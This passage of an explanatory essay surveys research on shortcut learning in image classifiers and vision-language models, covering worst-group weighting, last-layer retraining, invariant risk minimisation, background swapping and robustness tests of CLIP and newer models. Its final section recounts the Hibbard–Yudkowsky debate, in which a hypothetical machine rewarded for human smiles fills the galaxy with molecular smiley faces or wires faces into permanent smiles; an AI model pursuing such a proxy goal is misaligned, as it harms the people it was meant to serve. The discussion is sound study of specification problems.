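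Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between kinds of explanation. They replaced the human judge with another classifier. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, then trained the judge to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. On new networks trained on pictures of simple shapes, the judge was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time using heat maps and 80 to 89 per cent using lists of influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was often right even when the picture did not contain the cue.

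Explanations therefore contain more information about a hidden shortcut than people can see in them. But the judge learned from networks that the researchers had deliberately trained to use a particular cue, and a builder who could assemble such a training set would already know the shortcut.

### Giving the worst group more weight

Once a builder knows the shortcut, the most obvious correction is to change what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues, who made Waterbirds, replaced the average loss with the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Their method requires group labels for the training images but not for new images.

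Always training on the single worst group would be unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × loss on the group)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the network's parameters, counting each group in proportion to its weight. Suppose four groups start with weights of 25 per cent each, the step size is 0.5, and the losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0. After one update for each group, the weights are about 18, 18, 18 and 46 per cent. If the fourth group's loss falls below the others, its weight shrinks again.

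On its own this did surprisingly little. A large network can memorise the rare images, and then every group's training loss is close to zero and there is no worst group left to favour. The method worked much better when the researchers prevented memorising, either by stopping training early or by making weight decay far stronger than usual (10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds). The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images:

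| | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, worst-group loss | Hair colour, ordinary loss | Hair colour, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the ordinary loss, the same restrictions made the results worse. Training minimises the average loss, so a network that cannot memorise the exceptions ends up misclassifying them.

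Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,500 or so landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. Some drop in average accuracy is to be expected, because the background helps to classify images that have the same mix of groups as the training set.

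### Retraining the last layer

If a network has already learned what the birds look like, as the grey backgrounds suggest, it may be unnecessary to retrain all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, shortcut and all.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores, and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take images that the network has not trained on, keep all those in the smallest group, and pick the same number at random from each other group.
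4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random picks, and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on hair colour. The method takes minutes and does about as well as weighting the worst group throughout training. The result fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that training only the last layer without the shortcut removed most of the added errors.

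The method can reweight only the features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a digit above a car or truck. When the digit always indicated which vehicle was below it, they could not accurately recover the vehicle from the network's features, but they could when the digit was right 99 per cent of the time. They also tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised the share of shape answers from 21 to 34 per cent, while training a whole network on such pictures produced 81 per cent.

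### Looking for a rule that holds in every setting

Arjovsky and colleagues tried to do without labels for the shortcut. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, requires images from several settings, such as different hospitals, and a record of which setting each image came from. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every setting.

In their coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 80 per cent of one training set and 90 per cent of the other, the best single rule based on colour is 85 per cent confident. That is too confident for the first set and not confident enough for the second. Imagine multiplying all the classifier's scores by a factor slightly above 1. The loss on the first set would rise, with a slope of 0.087, and the loss on the second would fall, with a slope of −0.087. Ordinary training averages the two, so they cancel.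 Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty for each slope squared:

total = sum over settings of [loss + λ × (slope)²]

The squares do not cancel, so a large enough λ gives the colour rule a high penalty. The shape rule has a slope of zero, because its 75 per cent confidence is correct in both sets. On the test images with reversed colours, Arjovsky and colleagues' network reached 66.9 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary training. A rule based on shape alone can reach at most about 75 per cent.

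A shortcut can also look stable. Suppose the images have two shortcuts, colour and border, whose errors are independent. Colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in the first setting and 90 per cent in the second, while border matches it 90 per cent and then 80 per cent of the time. A rule could count how many of the two cues point to a label. In either setting, that label is right 97 per cent of the time if both cues point to it, and half the time if they disagree. The rule passes the test and is right 85 per cent of the time overall, but it ignores the shape. A third setting in which both cues were less reliable would reveal that the rule is unstable.

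Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a more general version of this in 2020. In a simple linear model, the method can fail unless there are more settings than shortcut features, and with non-linear features it can fail badly on data unlike the training data. Few builders could count their shortcut features, let alone find a larger number of hospitals. Independent comparisons of correction methods have had mixed results, and according to the reproducibility study, ordinary training sometimes did as well as or better than the special methods.

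### Putting the birds on new backgrounds

All three approaches need some images in which the shortcut and the label don't occur together. If every cow in the data stands on grass, there is no worst group to give more weight and no balanced set to retrain on. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) addresses this by creating the missing images, such as cows on other backgrounds.

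First, people mark which patches show the object in a few hundred training images (287 for Waterbirds). A small network learns from these to find the object in the remaining images. The program cuts out each object, and a second network fills the hole to complete the background. During training, the program resizes, moves or rotates each object and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

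Nobody has to label the backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95 per cent of waterbird pictures have water backgrounds, as do 5 per cent of landbird pictures. If each bird is given a background that is equally likely to come from either group of pictures, waterbirds and landbirds will both appear on water half the time.

The researchers compared methods on Waterbirds with and without the pictures in which bird and background disagree. These are the worst-group accuracies:

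| Method | With the exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Weighting the worst group | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Making features similar across settings (CORAL) | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | about 92% |

Without the exceptions, three of the corrections did worse than no correction. An earlier method, which also edits objects and backgrounds but needs an outline of every object, reached 79.1 per cent.

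Even with the exceptions, weighting the worst group did much worse here than the 91.4 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues reported after their most thorough search for good settings. One likely reason is that Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, while Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy to avoid using any knowledge of the groups.

Swapping backgrounds won't help if the shortcut is on the object, like surgical ink on a mole, or spread through the whole picture, like traces left by a scanner. It also removes useful evidence when the background should count, as when someone wants to identify a bird partly by its habitat.

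### Five methods on nine small datasets

Most of these results come from datasets with a fair number of exceptions, or from researchers testing their own methods. In April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, compared five corrections under harder conditions. Eight of its nine datasets had only 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset was a real collection of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size was a shortcut to its growth stage.

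Besides weighting the worst group and retraining the last layer, they tested three methods based on explanations. Two of them look for the direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the shortcut from those without it. P-ClArC removes that direction from every image's features, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses a counterfactual explainer to alter each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher looks at the altered image and thinks the correct label has not changed, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label and trains the network on the enlarged set. For example, if a bold watermark on an unsmiling face made the network answer "smiling", the altered image would become a new example of "not smiling".

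Averaging the study's published figures over all nine datasets, with correct group labels for the methods that need them, gives:

| Method | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Weighting the worst group | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the shortcut's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising the shortcut's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
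| Altered pictures checked by a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The teacher method had the highest mean accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But on one version of a set of tissue images from two hospitals, it left mean accuracy at 75.4 per cent and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Retraining the last layer gave the highest mean accuracy there, 81.8 per cent.

There are reasons to be careful with the ranking. Sidney Bender helped to devise the winning method. Its teacher, meant to stand in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have. Retraining the last layer used only eight images per group on most datasets, and the network had already memorised them, so there was hardly any loss left to reduce. Kirichenko and colleagues advise against retraining on such images. On the follicles, with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining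 scored 82.7 per cent, close to the teacher method's 83.9.

When a group had only two validation images, choosing settings was partly luck. Delzer and Bender say this is why some methods did better with faulty group labels than with correct ones.

The faulty labels came from clustering heat maps to find the groups automatically, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the horses. This worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. For hair colour, where the shortcut was gender, it produced no usable groups and often sorted the photographs by background colour instead. On one set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few pictures. Even where the method worked, the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done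 the same.

### Where the missing information comes from

None of these methods works from the original images and labels alone. Each relies on something that a person has added:

| Method | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|
| Weighting the worst group | The group of every training image |
| Retraining the last layer | A smaller set of new images with known groups |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Several settings in which the shortcut varies enough |
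| Background swapping | Marks that separate object from background, and the decision that the background should not count |
| Altered pictures checked by a teacher | A judgement on each altered picture |

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods that claim to need no group labels still use images with known groups to choose their settings. Some of these methods train a network once, treat the images it gets wrong as the rare group, and train again with more weight on those images.

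Better algorithms can reduce the extra information needed but not eliminate it, because when two rules fit the training data equally well, a preference for the bird over the background has to come from outside that data. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task. They had networks classify the background in Waterbirds pictures, which made the bird the shortcut, and got similar results. Their correction favors whichever feature predicts the labels in the balanced set.

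### Asking which rule was meant

A builder can let an algorithm find several rules that fit the training data and then choose between them, instead of supplying the information in advance. Teney and colleagues find such rules by training several networks that must rely on different features. The company Aligned AI has worked on both finding the rules and choosing between them.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, writing for the company, used it on their recreation of the tank story. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune CLIP, a network already trained on captioned pictures. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly. They then gave it unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. In a random sample of 30 of these, most of the 15 it rated most tank-like had no tank.

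Their algorithm then looked for a second rule that also explained the original labels and picked out the unlabelled pictures on which the two rules disagreed most. According to Leask and colleagues, the two most extreme pictures were enough for a person to see that the first rule relied on brightness and the second on tanks. The second rule classified the unlabelled pictures correctly. They gave no accuracy figures and did not explain how the algorithm finds the second rule, so this demonstrates the idea but is not much of a test.

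Aligned AI also released a benchmark, HappyFaces, for others to try. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed across it. In the labelled pictures, expression and word always agree, so the labels fit a classifier that recognises emotions and one that reads the word equally well. An algorithm has to produce both classifiers, since neither is more correct than the other. To do so, it uses unlabelled pictures, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY".

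The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on all four combinations of face and word. An algorithm that returned the word rule twice would score 75 per cent, because it would be right every time about the word and half the time about the face, so only higher scores show that it has found both rules. The task gets harder as the conflicting pictures become rarer. DivDis, an existing method that looks for classifiers that disagree on the unlabelled pictures, works best when about half of those pictures conflict. In real collections, conflicts may be a few per cent or less.

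A designer who knew that the candidates were the face and the word could crop the pictures and train on each part. That would be sensible in a real project, but it would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, which is meant for shortcuts the designer has not noticed.

Once an algorithm has both classifiers, it needs only one answer from a person to choose between them. If the person says a smiling face marked "SAD" should count as happy, the label refers to the expression. This is more efficient than ordinary labeling because the same answer determines how to label every other picture on which the classifiers disagree. Choosing among more classifiers takes more questions, since n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ of them.

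However, the person can choose only among the rules the algorithm has found. In the tank example, a picture of a tank in the dark and one of a bright, empty forest are enough to reject the brightness rule. They would not show whether the other rule responds to tanks or to any large vehicle. To find that out, someone would have to think of testing it on a picture of a truck.

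## Do larger models trained on more varied images still make this mistake?

Most of the corrections described so far depend on someone supplying pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong label. A large enough collection might already contain such pictures. Billions of photographs from the web include cows on beaches and waterbirds in forests, even though nobody searched for them.

### Why variety should help

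In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that the methods in use by 2017 made a mistake like the one in the tank story much less likely. Developers often adjust all their images to a similar overall brightness before training. They also use augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped, flipped, recoloured, brightened or darkened versions. If bright and dark copies of the same tank photo carry the same label, brightness predicts that label less well.

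The number of labels matters too. A cue with two values, such as bright and dark, can separate two classes perfectly. With 1,000 equally common classes, a rule that uses only this cue can predict only two of them, so it is right at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Branwen adds that pictures of so many classes come from many people, places and cameras. All the classes also share one network, so training gradually replaces tricks that work for a single class with features that help with many. Builders with only a few hundred pictures usually start from a network already trained on a large collection.

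This argument is incomplete. Having many classes prevents a network from classifying by background alone, but the background can still help it choose between the last few candidates. If a network has narrowed a picture down to a polar bear or a brown bear, snow is strong evidence for the polar bear, and using it lowers the loss just as it would with two classes.

### Learning from captions

Models trained on captioned pictures provide a test of the argument. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training on many image-text pairs from the web adjusts both networks so that each image's numbers match those of its own caption better than those of the other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and picks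 the label whose caption matches best.

CLIP did far better than networks trained on ImageNet when tested on shifted versions of ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was also less easily misled by shortcuts than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better than smaller ones. CLIP had more trouble with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text printed in the picture.

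Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested CLIP on objects pasted onto misleading backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and for UrbanCars, a similar set of city and country cars, and ordinary accuracy for ImageNet objects on backgrounds from random classes:

| Test | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, larger transformer | Larger transformer, background removed |
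|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.9% | 83.6% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 64.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet objects | 81.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

Without any training on Waterbirds, the larger CLIP beat the 60 to 75 per cent that ResNet-50s reached after ordinary training on it. It did better still with the background removed, so the background must have misled it on some pictures. The researchers used the correct label to choose which part of each picture to keep, which could have inflated the scores in the last column. This hardly mattered on Waterbirds, because cutting along the bird's true outline gave 96.7 per cent.

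### Cues that augmentation leaves alone

Augmentation weakens only the cues it varies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts among an image's frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies represent gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies represent fine detail.

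In the first experiment, ResNet-18 was trained on small generated images in four classes, one of which used only a narrow band of frequencies. The network learned that class first, whether its band was the lowest or the highest. What a network learns early therefore depends on which frequencies distinguish a class in the data, not on a fixed preference for coarse or fine patterns.

They then trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. To find which frequencies mattered for a class, they removed one at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Networks could still recognise a container ship or a Siamese cat from the top 5 per cent of frequencies for that class. When they kept only those frequencies in pictures of other things, the networks tended to classify these as container ships or Siamese cats too. Larger networks and three kinds of augmentation, including repainting the pictures in random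 styles, did not fully prevent such shortcuts.

Ten classes are too few to test Branwen's point about large collections. Branwen expected shortcuts to lessen with more classes, but Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues expected them to get worse, because a harder task gives a network more to gain from quick solutions.

### Polar bears on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual tests made CLIP look too robust, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's own weaknesses. They hand-labelled the backgrounds of animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, ran one version of CLIP on the photographs, and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. That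 version recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent of those on grass.

Other versions had the same trouble to varying degrees:

| Network and training data | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger), 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
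| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (largest), 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, filtered pairs (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Training the small network on five times as much data made almost no difference. A much larger network halved the drop, as did a moderately larger network trained on better-filtered data. The researchers concluded that ImageNet networks were more robust here than CLIP. That comparison is unfair to CLIP, because they had deliberately picked animals and backgrounds that a CLIP model did badly on.

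Some of the drop has causes other than the background. For example, a vulture usually spreads its wings in the sky and folds them in a tree. When Rubinstein and colleagues masked out the backgrounds, the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank only from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so the background accounted for less than half of it. For the same design trained on the filtered DataComp pairs, the drop was about 10 points with or without the background. That network may rely little on backgrounds, and the unusual photographs may just be harder to classify.

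Training with captions still rewards shortcuts. If nearly every picture with "polar bear" in its caption shows snow, matching snow to those words lowers the loss. Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version of CLIP learns this kind of shortcut when the background is prominent and strongly linked to the object. They also fine-tuned real CLIP networks on nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour 80 per cent of the time. Training with captions protected the networks from the shortcut no better than training with ordinary labels, even when the captions named the background colour. Stojnić and colleagues found that training with captions can also teach a network to use camera traces.

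### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Newer systems, called vision-language models, join an image network to a large language model and answer questions about pictures. They have no fixed list of labels, and their training data are too large for anyone to list which cues go with which answers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from the models' mistakes and looked for the cues that caused them.

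The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out those where something in the picture seemed to suggest the wrong answer, as an umbrella might suggest rain in a sunny scene. For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

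On the original 124 pictures, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. The best scored 37.9 per cent, although the same models got 64 to 85 per cent of ordinary questions right. A score below guessing means something drew the models towards particular wrong answers. The questions were selected from GPT-4o's mistakes, which exaggerates this effect because other models may share those mistakes. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best score was 51.5 per cent.

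Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent, which is still about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures with misleading cues was more effective. Its score on kinds of cue that were not in those pictures rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, though this was measured on only about 25 questions. Its score on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, perhaps because the same cues are usually helpful. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

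### Five legs and four stripes

A similar problem arises when the misleading cue is the object itself. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues edited pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer would be wrong. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed rows on game boards. Then they asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes or rows.

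The models were right about every unedited picture. On the edited pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their answers were the ones that would be right for the unedited versions. The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50 per cent. Without those questions, the average was about 11 per cent, and on questions about animals' legs it was 2.1 per cent.

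Later models have improved on parts of this test. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 35.7 per cent on the game boards and 33.1 per cent on the logos, compared with 0 and 12.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. In a separate test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2 per cent of original pictures but 15.1 per cent of altered ones, where another 84.5 per cent of its answers followed prior knowledge. These scores don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would miss a fifth leg, because those models are newer than the ones tested.

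### What the best models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half the questions include a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

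The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best averaged 86 per cent, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the figure would be 61 per cent. The estimates are higher because each model tends to miss the same questions each time.

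These numbers do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a panel of five to seven had got wrong in mid-2026. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after the questions were complete, and the best of them now answer nearly all the questions correctly on a single try.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Another language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84 per cent of cases. These percentages reflect the weaker models more than the strong ones, because the five best models produced only about 9 per cent of the wrong answers.

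### Shortcut or failure to see?

A model may miscount because it relies on a shortcut or because it can't see the picture clearly, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which. A person who saw a dog's legs only as a blur would sensibly guess four. A perfect score on unedited pictures doesn't prove that a model sees them clearly either, because the model could give the usual number without using the picture.

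There is evidence that the errors on extra legs come from a shortcut. Vo and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of models' image networks, and it got the leg counts right 95.3 per cent of the time, so the information had reached the language model, which did not make good use of it. This result must come from models other than the five commercial ones, because outsiders can't examine the inside of those. But removing or changing the background raised the five models' average accuracy over the whole test from 17 to 38 per cent and more than halved the share of usual answers. Making the scene less familiar should not have helped so much if the models had simply been unable to detect the details.

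In *Humanity's First Exam*, the clearest shortcuts are the 8 per cent of wrong answers in which a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition. Most of the visual mistakes look more like failures to perceive what is in the picture. They concern new pictures, which usually offer no familiar answer, and 16 per cent of the failed cases involved a mistake about an object partly hidden or overlapped by another.

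When Kelly and colleagues limited the reasoning of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistent score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision tasks. This fits the explanation that the model misreads the picture, an error that longer reasoning does little to correct.

Other tests also found that models perceive images poorly when knowledge offers little help. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 easy visual questions designed so that they can't be answered from knowledge alone, and it reports consistent weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent of them in July, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Some of these mistakes could still come from shortcuts that nobody has identified.

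### Associations that hold almost everywhere

Variety works best against shortcuts that are specific to one collection, such as one photographer's lighting or a source tag in the corner. A wider collection has many images that don't fit the shortcut, so a classifier that relies on it gets many training images wrong.

More varied training data helps much less with associations that hold almost everywhere people take pictures. Polar bears on grass make up about the same small share of two billion web pictures as of 400 million, which may be why the extra data barely helped on CounterAnimal. Dogs with five legs are rarer still. If one dog picture in 10,000 showed an unusual number of legs, learning to count them would become worthwhile only after about 1.2 million dog pictures, under the invented description lengths used earlier. For a shortcut that fails one time in 20, the equivalent figure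 was 6,300 examples. Larger networks and better-chosen data have reduced these mistakes more reliably than more data alone.

### New shortcuts from a small dataset

Even a model that has lost a shortcut in pretraining can pick it up again in fine-tuning, because the loss is then computed only on the new pictures. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a test based on this. Each task uses two similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and every training picture of one has, say, a snowy background, while every training picture of the other has a grassy one. As with the cows and camels, the model can fit the training pictures by using either the animal or the background, and a large pretrained network can already recognise snow very well.

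Such a link can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose that 5 per cent of these birds are photographed against an unusual background. A random set of 40 pictures has a 13 per cent chance of containing no exceptions. The average set contains two exceptions, which a large network can easily memorise.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP became less robust even after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is large but much narrower than the web. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a significant drop in robustness when researchers left CLIP's image network unchanged and trained only a new last layer on ImageNet. The features stayed the same, so the drop must have come from how the new layer weighted them.

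The brightness classifier in Leask, Armstrong and Gorman's recreation of the tank story was a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a pretrained network. Branwen had expected such a network to find it hard to ignore what it had learned about edges and shapes and rely on brightness alone.

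## What does this imply for AI systems meant to learn human goals?

If a machine chooses its actions so that a classifier keeps outputting "happy", the rule the classifier learned determines what the machine does, so a wrong rule leads to wrong actions as well as wrong labels. People were arguing about this problem well before researchers ran most of the experiments described so far.

### Smiles as a goal

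In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building intelligent machines that would love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when people were unhappy.

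Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that Hibbard's proposal would fail. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that a machine built this way might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would certainly not mistake a smiley face for a person.

The essay's argument begins with the number of possible rules for recognising smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A rule has to answer yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules.

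An image with two pixels, each either on or off, has four versions, and there are 2⁴, or 16, rules for sorting them into yes and no. If someone labels three of the versions, two rules still fit, and they give opposite answers on the fourth. The same happens with full-size images. Each newly labelled image halves the number of rules that fit, but exactly half of the remaining rules answer yes for any unlabelled image, so counting them gives no information about its label.

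Suppose an image classifier is trained on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and later encounters a molecular smiley face. One rule groups it with the smiles and another groups it with the cats and boats, and both fit the training images. According to Yudkowsky, the classifier's inductive bias determines which rule it learns, but the right rule depends on the designer's preferences.

People may not notice how much their own purposes affect how they classify things. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but Hibbard would not want a machine to count the painting as a happy person. Because such judgements feel obvious, people underestimate how much the training examples would have to convey.

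Some cases are also new to people, not only to machines. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American patient whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine what to do in her case, because nobody then was on life support and the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

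The essay also raises a separate problem, which is that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The classifier would have learned the intended rule, but smiles would be a poor stand-in for what Hibbard wanted, much as a radiologist's report is an imperfect stand-in for pneumonia. In 2004, Hibbard revised the proposal so that human expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then mass-produce things that expressed agreement.

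### Would a more capable machine see the difference?

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. In an email titled *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard added that a few primitive systems that fail trivially do not demonstrate a general problem.

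Hibbard had a point about the evidence. The essay's main example, the tank story, probably never happened, and more capable networks, such as the largest version of CLIP, rely less on some shortcuts.

A more capable machine can draw more distinctions, but its training still determines which of them affect its answer. As Yudkowsky notes, a computer can tell any two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but that doesn't mean it will label them differently. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks could recognise the birds in the Waterbirds dataset, yet often chose labels based on the background.

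### What the counting leaves out

Critics of the essay's count object that it treats all rules alike, while real learners strongly prefer some. Nearly all of the 2^(2^65,536) rules have no description shorter than a list of their answers for every possible image, and no real network could compute them. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so at 32 bits each it can represent at most 2^800,000,000 rules, a tiny fraction of the total. Training also doesn't pick from these rules at random. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, and all had much the same weaknesses.

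This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the count alone that a trained system will almost certainly have the wrong goal. But Yudkowsky concludes something different from the count, that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". The critics agree that inductive bias matters, but they and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it favours the rule people want. The experiments on classifiers show that it can favour either that rule or a different one.

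Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If labelled examples always leave the next case open, no program could learn to tell cats from dogs, yet many programs do. A standard theorem explains how. Suppose a learner considers only H different rules and finds one that fits all N of its training examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong on at most a share ε of new examples if

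N ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Fewer than 2^2,001 rules can be described in 2,000 bits or less. If the learner considers only these, about 139,000 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure of at least 99 per cent accuracy. Preferring short rules therefore makes learning possible despite the enormous number of rules.

However, the theorem covers only new examples from the training distribution, which may never include a molecular smiley face. The essay likewise claims only that success in training guarantees nothing in a different context, which doesn't imply that learning is impossible.

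People often learn each other's concepts from a few examples and apply them correctly in new settings, probably because they have similar brains, experiences and purposes. A machine trained on a vast amount of human writing might acquire some of the same preferences among rules that fit the examples.

### Language models and the smiley faces

Language models provide some evidence for this. If someone asks a current model whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a good way to make people happy, it answers no, even though nobody had to give it a list of labelled smiley faces.

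This counts against part of the essay. Yudkowsky said the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which he thought no training data could fully convey. The essay also compared Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing chess games and expecting it to play well, which was meant to sound naive. Neural networks trained on chess games and positions now play very well. Learning a complicated human category from examples has also turned out to be much more feasible than the essay suggests.

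The smiley-face question is an easy test, though, because people have discussed it online for about twenty years and the models have probably read the answer. A case like Terri Schiavo's, before anyone had argued about it, would be a harder test, and people might disagree about the correct answer.

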